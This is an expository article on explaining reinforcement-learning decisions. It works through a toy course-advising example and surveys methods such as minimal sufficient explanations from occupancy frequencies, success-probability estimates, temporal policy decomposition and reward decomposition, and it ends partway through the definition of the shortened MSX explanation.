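# Explaining reinforcement-learning decisions through value components, action influence and historical precedents

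## How an agent chooses an action, and what people ask about the choice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Engineers have used it to train programs that play games and control robots. A related field, planning under uncertainty, computes good actions from a description of the environment and uses most of the same mathematics. In both, the agent picks the action with the highest expected total reward, but a person who receives its recommendation often cannot tell how it arrived at that figure.

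Research on explainable reinforcement learning tries to close this gap. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they explain: an agent's overall behaviour, one stretch of that behaviour, or one action in one situation. Explaining one action is difficult mostly because its value depends largely on what happens later.

### Markov decision processes

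The standard description of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $R(s,a)$, the number the agent collects for taking $a$ in $s$. (If the reward is random, $R(s,a)$ is its average.) "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists poor state design among the things that can break this assumption. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for every state.

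The agent maximises the return, the sum of all rewards still to come. Later rewards can be given less weight through a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. According to Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the discount keeps the sum finite when the process never ends and favours rewards that arrive sooner. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The quantity $1-\gamma$ can also be read as the chance that the process stops at the next step. When the number of steps is known in advance, $\gamma$ can be 1.

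The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the return the agent can expect from $s$ if it follows $\pi$. The Q-value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return if the agent takes $a$ in $s$, whatever $\pi$ recommends there, and follows $\pi$ from then on. For the optimal policy, the one that no other policy beats from any state, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

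In words, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. To act optimally, the agent looks up $Q^*(s,a)$ for each available action and takes the one with the largest value. The same equation holds for any other policy, with the value of that policy's next action in place of the maximum.

Realistic problems have far too many states to list, so a factored MDP describes each state by the values of named variables, such as the current term or the grade in each course. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, built one that advises computer science students on their elective courses. Its pass probabilities come from the records of 14,000 undergraduates at the University of Waterloo. The model's 117.4 million states are all combinations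 of a few readable variables. For explanation, the readable names matter as much as the saving in space, because a student can understand "six courses completed" but not "state 80,412,977".

### A student with two terms to plan

Like Khan and colleagues, Dodson, Mattei and Goldsmith (2011) chose course advice as their subject. In *A Natural Language Argumentation Interface for Explanation Generation in Markov Decision Processes*, they built an adviser for students taking a computer science minor at the University of Kentucky. Course advice is a suitable example because a course is worth taking partly for what it makes possible later. A toy version with invented numbers can show this.

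A student has two terms left and takes one course in each. In term 1 the student chooses between Programming, which leaves free time worth 1, and Statistics, which leaves free time worth 2. In term 2 the choice is between Algorithms and Data Analysis. Algorithms leaves no free time, and passing it earns core credit worth 10. Data Analysis leaves free time worth 2, and passing it earns elective credit worth 8. The first course affects the chance of passing the second. After Programming, the chance is 0.8 for Algorithms and 0.5 for Data Analysis. After Statistics, it is 0.4 for Algorithms and 0.6 for Data Analysis. Rewards are not discounted. A factored MDP for this problem needs four variables: the term, the first course, whether the student has earned the core credit, and whether the student has earned the elective credit.

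We solve such a problem by working backwards from the end. After Programming, Algorithms is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and Data Analysis is worth 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, so the student should take Algorithms. After Statistics, Algorithms is worth 4 and Data Analysis is worth 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8, so the student should take Data Analysis. Adding the free time from term 1 gives the totals for all four routes.

| Term 1 | Term 2 | Free time | Expected credit | Total |
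|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Algorithms | 1 + 0 | 8 (core) | 9 |
| Programming | Data Analysis | 1 + 2 | 4 (elective) | 7 |
| Statistics | Algorithms | 2 + 0 | 4 (core) | 6 |
| Statistics | Data Analysis | 2 + 2 | 4.8 (elective) | 8.8 |

The Q-value of a first course is the total of its better route: 9 for Programming and 8.8 for Statistics. The agent recommends Programming.

The margin is only 0.2, so small changes to the model would reverse the recommendation. Statistics would score higher if the chance of passing Algorithms after Programming were below 0.78 instead of 0.8, if the discount factor were below about 0.83, or if the student put 7 per cent more weight on free time than the model does. The student could follow the advice without worrying much about the reasons if the margin were 5, but at 0.2 even a small disagreement with the model ought to change the decision. The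 student can only spot such a disagreement by knowing what the recommendation is based on.

### Planning with a model and learning without one

The calculation used the pass chances and the rewards directly, which is called planning. Given a model, meaning the transition probabilities and the reward function, dynamic programming methods apply the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle. Murphy notes that the model is typically unknown, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) makes this part of its definition of reinforcement learning. The agent then has to learn from experience. Some agents learn a model first and plan with it, while model-free agents estimate Q-values or a policy directly from the rewards they receive.

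Q-learning, a standard model-free method, keeps an estimate of every Q-value and corrects it after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state and $\alpha$ is a small learning rate. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the estimate for Algorithms after Programming has reached its correct value of 8. The next student to pass moves it up to 8.2, and the next to fail moves it down to 7.2. A single failure therefore shifts the estimate by 0.8, four times the margin between the two first-term courses. Plain averages would be steadier, but reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.2 would still take the records of nearly 800 students on each of the two best routes. An agent with less experience may well recommend Statistics, and the true explanation would then be an estimation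 error rather than any feature of the courses.

A planner has the pass chances and the rewards available for an explanation. Even after perfect learning, a model-free agent has only a table of Q-values, or a neural network that approximates one, and neither contains the 0.8 or the 10. This limits which explanations are possible. Khan and colleagues compute theirs from the full specification of the MDP, and Dodson and colleagues also need the transition probabilities when they compare later actions. The method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) needs no model, but someone has to split the reward into meaningful types before training starts. Madumal, Miller and colleagues also explain model-free agents in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2020). They draw a diagram by hand of which variables influence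 which, and fit the strength of the influences to the agent's experience.

### Why 9 against 8.8 explains so little

The agent chose Programming because its Q-value is 9 and the other action's is 8.8. This answer is true, but few students would be content with it. Khan and colleagues frame explaining a decision as explaining why the chosen action has the highest expected utility, and the two Q-values only restate that it does.

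Quite different facts can produce the same Q-value. Taking Algorithms after Programming is worth 8 because it offers a 0.8 chance of a reward of 10. A certain reward of 8 would have the same value in the agent's table, but a student who dreads failing would not consider the two equal. Adding different kinds of reward together also hides information. Juozapaitis and colleagues give the example of a car that swerves in a racing game. Nobody can tell from the Q-value alone whether the car swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid a crash.

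The units do not help either. Multiplying every reward in the course example by ten makes Programming lead by 2 instead of 0.2, but changes neither the best policy nor the student's situation. Khan and colleagues observe that in most applications, utilities express a preference among states and do not measure anything tangible like money or time. Madumal and colleagues, whose agents play the strategy game StarCraft II, likewise argue that rewards alone do not form meaningful explanations "because they are merely numbers".

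"Why not Statistics?" is harder still, because it concerns a term that never took place. The policy gives one action per state and no information about where a different action would have led, so Madumal and colleagues hold that a policy alone is not enough for "why not" questions. Statistics does have a Q-value, 8.8, but it assumes that the student takes Data Analysis next. A student who plans to take Algorithms next might ask the same question, and for that student the Statistics route is worth 6. The gap between Programming and Statistics is then 3, because Programming doubles the chance of passing Algorithms. For a student who plans to take Data Analysis, the gap is 0.2, and the reasons involve a trade between credit and free time.

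### "Why this and not that?"

Philosophers and psychologists call such questions contrastive. Miller (2017) reviewed their work on how people explain things to each other in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, and concluded that people who ask why P happened want to know why it happened instead of some Q. He calls Q the foil, and people often leave it unspoken. Someone who misreads the foil answers the wrong question. When asked why he robbed banks, the bank robber Willie Sutton reportedly replied that that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks instead of other businesses, but the questioner probably wanted to know why he robbed at all.

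In *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), Miller adds that people ask these questions when an event surprises them, and that the foil tends to resemble the fact. People are more likely to ask "why a crow rather than a magpie?" than "why a crow rather than an emu?". An answer only has to cite the differences between the two cases, which is usually much easier than explaining either in full.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) provides some direct evidence about automated decisions. Its 15 participants saw plans for three scenarios and asked 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions, 6 were "what" and 5 were "how". The researchers classed 89.9 per cent of the total as contrastive questions about a particular decision. That percentage probably overstates the support for the theory, because the largest group, with 75 questions,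 asks why an action is in the plan "rather than not being used", and almost any plain "why A?" fits that description. Only 35 questions took the more specific form of why action A was chosen in this state and not action B.

Still, people with a choice of their own to make often ask why one action is better than another. Khan and colleagues showed course recommendations with explanations to 37 students, who repeatedly wanted to know this, especially when they would have picked the other action. Madumal and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Lim, Dey and Avrahami that people most often want "why" and "why not" explanations. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) set out to explain patterns of behaviour across many episodes, and one of the questions they recast in those terms is why an agent prefers one action to another.

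Two more of Miller's findings about good explanations are hard to reconcile with an MDP. People expect one or two selected causes, hardly ever the complete set. They also find causes more satisfying than probabilities, but an MDP consists largely of probabilities, and its Q-values average over all possible outcomes. An explainer therefore has to decide what to leave out and whether to mention probabilities at all.

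Researchers have proposed four kinds of answer to the student who asks why they should take Programming rather than Statistics. Khan and colleagues would reply that Programming is expected to lead to a pass in Algorithms about 0.8 times, more than any other first course. Juozapaitis and colleagues would say that Programming gains more in core credit than it loses in free time and elective credit. Madumal and colleagues, and in a different way Dodson and colleagues, would say that Programming prepares the student for Algorithms and so makes Algorithms worth taking next. Dodson and colleagues also keep a database of past students' grades, so they could add that students who took Programming first have passed Algorithms more often.

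## How often the action leads to valuable states

### The variable that matters most

A simple way to explain a recommendation is to name the feature of the situation that matters most. Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues tried this in *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, with an assistant that trains power plant operators. The trainee has to steady the water level in a steam generator's drum, and an MDP supplies the right valve movement for every state. An expert had written the assistant's explanations by hand, each based on a single variable. For example, the reason given for closing the feed-water valve was that the plant was generating no power. Writing these explanations took a lot of the expert's time, so the team looked for a way to compute this "relevant variable".

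Their rule changes one variable at a time and measures how far the value of the state can move:

$$\text{rel}_s(X) = \max_{s' \in N_X(s)} V(s') - \min_{s' \in N_X(s)} V(s')$$

Here $N_X(s)$ contains the states that agree with $s$ on every variable except possibly $X$. The variable with the largest result becomes the explanation. If several variables tie, a second rule counts how many of the altered states call for a different action. Together, the rules picked the expert's variable in all ten test cases. In *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2008), Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues tested each rule separately on 30 states. Both rules' choices mostly matched the expert's, and the value-based rule gave more specific answers.

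In the course example, a student's state at the start of term 2 is worth 8 after Programming and 6.8 after Statistics. The relevance of the first course is therefore 1.2, and changing that course also changes the best action. "Take Algorithms, because you took Programming" is a reasonable explanation at that point, but it doesn't help in term 1, when the student has taken nothing yet and wants to know what Programming will lead to. The formula also doesn't contain the action, so it picks the same variable whichever action someone asks about. Khan and colleagues still filled in ready-made sentences, but they allowed more than one variable and looked at the action's effects over all later steps.

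### Counting visits to states

Their method rests on the occupancy frequency, the expected (discounted) number of times a policy $\pi$ visits a state $s'$ after starting in $s_0$:

$$\lambda^\pi_{s_0}(s') = \delta(s',s_0) + \gamma \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\,\lambda^\pi_{s_0}(s)$$

The symbol $\delta(s',s_0)$ is 1 if $s'$ is the starting state and 0 otherwise, so the starting state gets one visit for free. Every further visit comes from some earlier state. The count for $s'$ therefore adds up the counts of all states that can lead there, each multiplied by the chance of that move and by the discount factor. Multiplying each state's frequency by its reward gives the value of the policy:

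$$V^\pi(s_0) = \sum_{s} \lambda^\pi_{s_0}(s)\,R(s,\pi(s))$$

A student who takes Programming visits the start of term 1 once and the start of term 2 once, and a 0.8 chance of passing Algorithms gives an expected 0.8 passes. The value is 1 × 1 for free time in term 1, plus 1 × 0 for free time in term 2, plus 0.8 × 10 for the core credit, which makes 9. The Bellman equation also gives 9, but it combines everything after the first step into one number, while the frequencies keep each source of reward separate.

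With one entry for every state, the list for the Waterloo course adviser would be far too long to read, so Khan and colleagues group the entries. They split the reward into reward variables and put all states in which a reward variable has the same value into one "scenario". The value of the policy then has one term per value of each reward variable:

$$V^\pi(s_0) = \sum_{R} \sum_{r} \lambda^\pi_{s_0}(R=r)\, r$$

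The Waterloo course adviser has two reward variables, one for completing six electives and one for covering three subject areas. Each has two possible values, so there are only four terms. The toy example has seven terms, because core credit can be 0 or 10, elective credit can be 0 or 8, and free time can be 0, 1 or 2. The only nonzero terms for Programming are core credit = 10 (worth 8) and free time = 1 (worth 1).

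A frequency is the average number of times a state occurs, so it can exceed 1, unlike a probability. For example, the student is without new core credit 1.2 times on average, once in term 1 and 0.2 times in term 2.

### From frequencies to sentences

Each term can fill one of three ready-made sentences:

- If the recommended action leads to the scenario at least twice as often as the next best action does, the sentence presents it as the only action likely to lead there, gives the count and adds that this is higher than for any other action.
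- If its count is the highest by a smaller margin, the sentence gives the count and adds "which is as high as any other action".
- Otherwise the sentence gives only the count.

The first two also have versions for the lowest count, which are used for scenarios the student would rather avoid. In one explanation, the Waterloo adviser recommends CS343 and CS448 because they are likely to lead to six completed courses by the final term "about 0.86 times", as high as any other action. This wording covers both an exact tie and a clear lead of less than double, so the student cannot tell whether another pair of courses would do just as well.

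A larger problem is that such sentences can support the wrong action. Statistics followed by Data Analysis leads to elective credit 0.6 times and Programming followed by Algorithms never does, so Statistics also qualifies for the strongest of the three sentences. Khan, Poupart and Black described an earlier version of the method in *Explaining Recommendations Generated by MDPs*. It used a fixed order of preference to choose which sentence to show, putting scenarios with several high rewards before those with one, and immediate rewards before later ones. This order did not guarantee that the chosen sentence was enough to justify the action.

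### The minimal sufficient explanation

The 2009 method adds this guarantee. Khan and colleagues call an explanation sufficient if its terms prove that the recommended action is optimal, and minimal if no smaller set of terms would do. In the clearer notation of Khan, Poupart and Black, in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, an explanation $E$ has the value

$$V_E = \sum_{i \in E} \lambda_i\, r_i + \sum_{j \notin E} \lambda_j\, r^{\min}_j$$

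where $r^{\min}_j$ is the lowest value that the reward variable in term $j$ can take. The included terms count in full, and the omitted ones count as if every visit earned the worst possible reward. The algorithm has five steps:

1. For each value of each reward variable, find the set of states that earn it.
2. Compute how often each action, followed by the optimal policy, leads to that set.
3. For the recommended action, compute the gain of each term, $\lambda_i (r_i - r^{\min}_i)$, which is the amount by which including the term raises $V_E$.
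4. Sort the terms by gain and include them from the top until $V_E$ exceeds the Q-value of every other action.
5. Turn the included terms into sentences.

The result is a proof because $V_E$ can never be higher than the true value of the action. If $V_E$ exceeds the value of every alternative, the omitted terms cannot make any of those alternatives better than the chosen action. Adding the terms with the largest gains first gives the shortest explanation, since each term's gain does not depend on which others are included.

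Counting omitted terms at the worst-case reward matters when rewards can be negative, because dropping a term could hide a penalty and make a poor action look good. It also keeps explanations shorter when all rewards are positive, because counting omitted terms as zero would understate their contribution and require more sentences than necessary.

Poupart, Khan and Black (2010) give a small numerical example in *Explaining Automated Policies for Sequential Decision Making*. Completing six courses and covering three areas are each worth 100. The best action achieves them 0.67 and 0.95 times, for a total of 162, and the runner-up achieves them 0.25 and 0.68 times, for a total of 93. The areas alone contribute 95 to the best action, which is more than the runner-up's total, so one sentence about the areas is a minimal sufficient explanation (MSE).

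The student who reads that sentence cannot check the proof, because it doesn't give the two rewards or the runner-up's total of 93. The sentences leave out utilities on purpose because Poupart and colleagues consider them harder to grasp. The proof also holds only within the model, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot justify the transition probabilities or the rewards. If the true chance of passing Algorithms after Programming were 0.75, Statistics would be the better choice, but the algorithm would still produce a valid proof from the 0.8 in the model.

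### Adding a constant to every reward

Reward numbers are partly arbitrary, so a designer could add 50 to all of them without meaning anything by it. Khan and colleagues prove that the MSE stays the same under such a change, and also when someone multiplies all rewards by a positive number. The reason is easiest to see from what an explanation leaves out:

$$V^{\pi^*} - V_E = \sum_{j \notin E} \lambda_j\,(r_j - r^{\min}_j)$$

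An explanation is sufficient when the gains of the omitted terms add up to less than the best action's lead over the runner-up. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises $r_j$ and $r^{\min}_j$ equally, so the gains do not change. The frequencies do not change either, because they depend on the transitions and the policy. With $K$ reward variables and a horizon of $h$ steps, the frequencies for each variable add up to $h$, so the value of every action rises by $cKh$ and the lead stays the same. In the course example, adding 1 to every value of free time raises Programming to 11 and Statistics to 10.8, still 0.2 apart. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant scales the gains and the lead by the same factor. A designer who sees an explanation change can therefore rule out a uniform shift or rescaling of the rewards as the cause.

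The argument holds only if every action leads to the same number of steps. Suppose the Programming route were worth 9 but ended after one term, while the Statistics route were worth 8.8 over two. Adding 0.3 per term would raise Programming to 9.3 and Statistics to 9.4, so the agent would recommend Statistics instead. In a problem like this, the constant rewards the agent for continuing, so the explanation should change too.

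### When a cost appears as a reason

In the course example, the term with the largest gain is core credit = 10, which is worth 8. Free time is omitted, so it counts as its minimum of 0, and the explanation has a value of 8. This is below the 8.8 of Statistics, so the algorithm has to add free time = 1, which raises the value to 9 and makes the explanation sufficient.

The strongest sentence, which says that only one action is likely to lead to a state, applies to both the core credit and free time = 1. Programming is the only first course likely to lead to the core credit, which it does about 0.8 times. It also leads to free time = 1 once, while Statistics leaves free time of 2 in both terms. The student will read that Programming is the only action likely to lead to free time = 1, "which is higher than any other action". This is accurate, but it presents a drawback of Programming as an advantage.

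Khan and colleagues extended their system to answer "why A and not B?" by filling in the same terms for the student's preferred action. Here, the values for core credit would be 0.8 for Programming and 0 for Statistics, and the values for free time = 1 would be 1 and 0. The student would still not learn that Statistics offers more free time, because that fact is in the term free time = 2, which the explanation for Programming does not include.

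The algorithm ranks terms by how much they contribute to the recommended action, not by how much they differ between the two actions. The same thing happens in the example by Poupart and colleagues, where the best action leads by 42 on completed courses and by 27 on areas, yet the single sentence is about the areas. This may be fine for someone checking that the action is worth taking at all, but a ranking of the differences would be more useful to someone comparing two actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues use such a ranking to build their shortened explanation, the MSX.

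### How short the explanations are

Khan and colleagues computed explanations for 182 starting states of the course adviser and 382 of a second model, which prompts people with dementia through washing their hands. The second model's explanations are for the caregiver, who has to judge whether a prompt makes sense. The ratios in the table are averages, and a ratio close to 1 means the second-best action is nearly as good as the best one.

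| Terms in the explanation | Course advising: states | Course advising: runner-up ÷ best | Handwashing: states | Handwashing: runner-up ÷ best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 0.46 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 48 | 0.81 | 142 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0 | – | 94 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 119 | 0.68 |
| 5 | – | – | 2 | 0.61 |
| 6 | – | – | 25 | 0.69 |

Explanations get longer as the runner-up gets closer, except in the row with only two cases. This follows from the formula for the omitted gains, because little can be omitted when the lead is small. The toy example, with a ratio of 0.98, needs every nonzero term.

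The course-advising explanations needed one or two terms out of four, but none could have needed more than two, because each of the two reward variables has two values and the lower value always has a gain of zero. In 48 of 182 states, the algorithm left out no term that could matter. Handwashing is the better test because its three reward variables have 19 values in total, which leaves 16 terms that could matter, and six were always enough.

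Computing the frequencies is the slow part, because the work can grow with the cube of the number of states. Khan and colleagues avoid most of this work by using decision diagrams, which store a function compactly by merging states with identical values. On an ordinary laptop of the time, an explanation took about 1 second for course advising and 4 seconds for handwashing, not counting the time to compute the optimal policy and the second-best action. Course advising has over 500 times as many states but was faster because its reward function is simpler.

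### If nobody has a model

The method does not cover model-free agents, which Khan and colleagues leave to future work. *Policy Explanation and Model Refinement in Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Khan, 2013) partly addresses this limitation. An agent that learns from experience has to try actions that may turn out badly, and an adviser often cannot do that with people. Someone who distrusts a recommendation will not follow it, so the system cannot learn whether it was good. In such settings the designers have to supply a model anyway, and an explanation can draw on it. Khan adds that if an expert rejects the explanation, the model probably has a fault, and develops methods for correcting the model from this feedback.

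The reply works for course advice but not for an agent that has learned to play a game or control a robot without a model. Such an agent can learn the frequencies directly instead. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) does this with "belief maps", which record the states an agent expects to visit after each action. In blackjack, the learned maps and the rewards were enough to recover the agent's table of Q-values, as the formula of frequency times reward implies. Subtracting the second-best action's map from the best action's map shows where the expected visits differ.

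### Learning the chance of success

Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew (2019), in *Memory-Based Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, consider only one scenario, reaching the goal. Their agent moves through a grid and remembers each state and action of the current attempt. For each state-action pair, it counts how often it has used the pair, $T_t$, and how often it has done so in an attempt that reached the goal, $T_s$. The probability of success is $T_s / T_t$.

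*Explainable Robotics Systems in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, 2023) gives the Q-value and success probability of each action from the starting square. Going down has a Q-value of −0.181 and a success probability of 0.736, going right has −0.411 and 0.656, and going up or left has −0.998 and 0. "A 73.6% probability of successfully reaching the goal" is easier to understand than a Q-value of −0.181.

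The figure covers the agent's whole training, though, including early attempts when it had learned very little. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, tested the method on a simulated robot that can reach a table by symmetrical left and right routes. After 50 attempts, the success probabilities were 70 per cent for right and 48 per cent for left. In a second experiment, where 10 per cent of moves could go astray, they were 51 per cent for right and 69 per cent for left. Cruz and colleagues attribute the reversal to which route the robot happened to explore first. "I went right because it had the highest probability of success" is therefore a fair report of the robot's experience, but a person would be wrong to conclude from it that the right-hand route is inherently better.

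After 300 attempts, moving left, moving right and staying in the same room all had similar success probabilities. A competent robot that stays put wastes a step but can still reach the table later, so the success probability cannot explain why it should move. The discounted Q-value falls with every wasted step, so it does give a reason to move.

The 2020 work adds two ways to get the probability without storing past attempts. One learns it alongside the Q-values:

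$$P(s,a) \leftarrow P(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,\varphi + P(s',a') - P(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Here $\varphi$ is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, and $a'$ is its next action. The rule has the same form as a Q-value update, with success in place of reward and no discount. It estimates the undiscounted occupancy frequency of one scenario, the completed task.

The other way converts a Q-value directly. If the only reward is $R^T$ at the goal, $n$ steps away, the Q-value is roughly $R^T\gamma^n$, so the robot can work out $n$ from it. Cruz and colleagues then turn this distance into a "probability", which for moves that never go astray is

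$$\hat P = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R^T} + 1$$

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off. The formula needs no extra memory, and its results were closer to the counted success rates than those of the learned table. But distance and risk are different things. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal that the robot is certain to reach in ten steps gets a success probability of 77 per cent. Cruz and colleagues also used the formula for a robot arm that sorts objects from camera images, and obtained 59 per cent for grabbing an object and 38 per cent for moving left. They had no counted success rates to compare with these figures, because the counting method cannot cope with images.

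Even a correct success probability explains a choice only if the agent's goal is success. If Statistics left free time worth 3 in term 1 instead of 2, its total would be 9.8 and the agent would recommend it, although the chance of passing the second course is 0.6 after Statistics and 0.8 after Programming. An explanation based on success probability would then favor Programming, contradicting the agent's recommendation. An MSE cannot contradict the recommendation in this way, because it must account for enough of the total to beat every alternative.

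### Discounted counts

Discounting also makes the frequencies hard to interpret, because a discounted count is not a number of events. One explanation from the handwashing model gives "about 12.71 times" as the frequency of needing no prompt. With the model's discount factor of 0.95, the frequencies of all states over the 100-step process add up to only about 19.9, so 12.71 is nearly two thirds of the total. A nurse who compared 12.71 with the 100 steps might instead conclude that the person needs prompting most of the time.

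Khan and colleagues reply that the count is an ordinary expected number of visits if we read the discount as a chance of stopping, here 5 per cent per step. This is a good answer if the process really can stop at any moment. They concede that the numbers may seem unintuitive if the designer chose the discount only to make the computation easier, and Poupart and colleagues list explaining the discount's effect as future work. The course adviser has no discount. The version they showed to students gave a "79% chance" of completing the electives instead of a number of times.

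### When the rewards arrive

A total over all steps also doesn't show timing. The 2008 sentences could include the word "immediately" when the next step alone might lead to the valuable scenario, but the 2009 sentences no longer included it. In the course example, Programming is 1 behind Statistics in term 1 and 1.2 ahead in term 2. Neither the Q-values nor the frequencies show this reversal, which matters to a student who may leave after one term.

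Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split the total by time step. They choose an outcome $o$, such as a reward or an event, and define its expected value $h$ steps after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$O_h^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,o(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1}) \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\,\bigr]$$

If the outcome is an event, $O_h^\pi$ is the probability that the event happens at step $h$. Adding up these probabilities, each multiplied by $\gamma^h$, gives the event's occupancy frequency, and multiplying that frequency by the event's reward gives its share of the Q-value. Temporal Policy Decomposition thus provides all the information in Khan and colleagues' formula and also shows how likely the event is at each step.

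The agent can learn these numbers without a model. For each horizon, it estimates the total over that many steps, using its estimate for the next shorter horizon at the following state. Subtracting each total from the one for the next longer horizon, then removing the discount, gives the outcome at a single step. For Programming, the totals after one and two terms are 1 and 9, so the terms contribute 1 and 8. For Statistics, the totals are 2 and 8.8, so the terms contribute 2 and 6.8. The agent can learn about one policy from data gathered while following another. This is essential for "why not?" questions, which concern actions that a trained agent rarely takes.

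A simpler approach is to show the most likely future after each action, but Ruggeri and colleagues object that this can leave out much of what might happen. The course example supports their objection. The most likely future after Programming is a pass in Algorithms, worth 1 + 10 = 11. The most likely future after Statistics is a pass in Data Analysis, worth 2 + 2 + 8 = 12. This comparison makes Programming look worse than Statistics, even though Programming is the recommended course.

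The method was tested on a simulated taxi that has to collect and deliver a passenger before its fuel runs out. Each move uses one unit of fuel, and the taxi has a 10 per cent chance of getting stuck in traffic. The event probabilities show how one unit of fuel changes the plan. With 10 units, the taxi most likely picks up the passenger after 4 or 5 steps and finishes after 9 or 10. With 9 units, it heads for the petrol station, and the pickup comes only after about 18 steps.

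In another state, the policy ranks moving south above moving east. If the taxi goes south, it will most likely deliver the passenger at step 7, but it has about a 0.5 chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Going east carries a similar risk and takes longer because the taxi has to refuel. An owner who saw only that south has the higher Q-value would not know that the best available action fails about half the time. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest using such findings to adjust the penalties in the reward function.

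Ruggeri and colleagues also compared the learned probabilities with exact ones. The average error was equivalent to about two percentage points or less for every event, but the largest error was 0.28 for actions that the policy chose and 0.78 for actions it did not choose. They conclude that the explanations are reliable. This is true on average, but a contrastive explanation always includes an action that the policy did not choose, and the largest error occurred for such actions. They propose adding confidence intervals in future work.

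Including the timing also makes an explanation longer. With six types of event over about 30 steps, each action has 180 probabilities, whereas an MSE for handwashing has at most six terms.

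## Which kinds of reward the action gains and gives up

### One Q-value for each kind of reward

The three kinds of reward in the course example are core credit, elective credit and free time. In the minimal sufficient explanation (MSE) for Programming, free time counts in Programming's favour, although Statistics leaves more of it. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by comparing two actions on one kind of reward at a time.

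Their agent receives a list of rewards at each step instead of a single number. Each entry $R_c(s,a)$ is a reward component, one meaningful type of reward. The components add up to the ordinary reward, and the agent still maximises only the total:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a)$$

Each component has its own Q-value, which counts the return from that component alone:

$$Q_c^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R_c(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\Bigr]$$

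The expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values, so the component Q-values add up to the ordinary one:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c^\pi(s,a)$$

This holds only if all the components describe the same policy. Under the best policy in the course example, Programming has component values of 8 for core credit, 0 for elective credit and 1 for free time. Statistics has values of 0, 4.8 and 4 for the same components.

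Khan and colleagues also split the total by reward, but their method needs a model. An agent can learn component Q-values from experience without one.

### The reward difference explanation

To explain why an agent prefers $a_1$ to $a_2$, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract one list of component values from the other. The result is the reward difference explanation (RDX):

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

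A bar chart shows the advantages of $a_1$ above the line and its disadvantages below. For Programming against Statistics, the bars are +8 for core credit, −4.8 for elective credit and −3 for free time. The student can see that the two courses differ a great deal but that the differences almost cancel, which the total values of 9 and 8.8 don't show.

The bars also help a student whose priorities differ from the model's. If free time counts $w$ times as much as the model assumes, Programming is worth $8 + w$ and Statistics $4.8 + 4w$. Statistics is therefore worth more when $w$ is above about 1.07, which the student can work out without running the planner again.

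The shortcut fails for large changes in the weights. If free time counted more than twice as much, the student would do better to take Data Analysis after Programming, and the 8 for core credit would be based on a plan that no longer makes sense. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the limitations of the approach. The component values belong to one policy, so they don't show what a policy optimised for other weights would achieve.

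Researchers outside explainable AI also separate amounts from weights. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) estimates how much of each tactically meaningful feature will follow a footballer's action, separately from the feature's weight. Its values describe how the players in the data went on to play, which may be far from the best play available. Among explanations based on expected outcomes, Saulières counts 16 works that describe expected states and 10 that describe expected rewards, often through reward decomposition.

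### Shortening the list

Three bars are easy to read, but some agents would need many more. The reward for OpenAI's Dota 2 agent combined over ten types, including kills, deaths and net worth. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a shortened RDX, called a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which has a positive and a negative half.

The positive half contains the fewest advantages that outweigh all disadvantages. If $d$ is the total size of the disadvantages, then

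$$\text{MSX}^+ = \text{the smallest set } M \text{ with } \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

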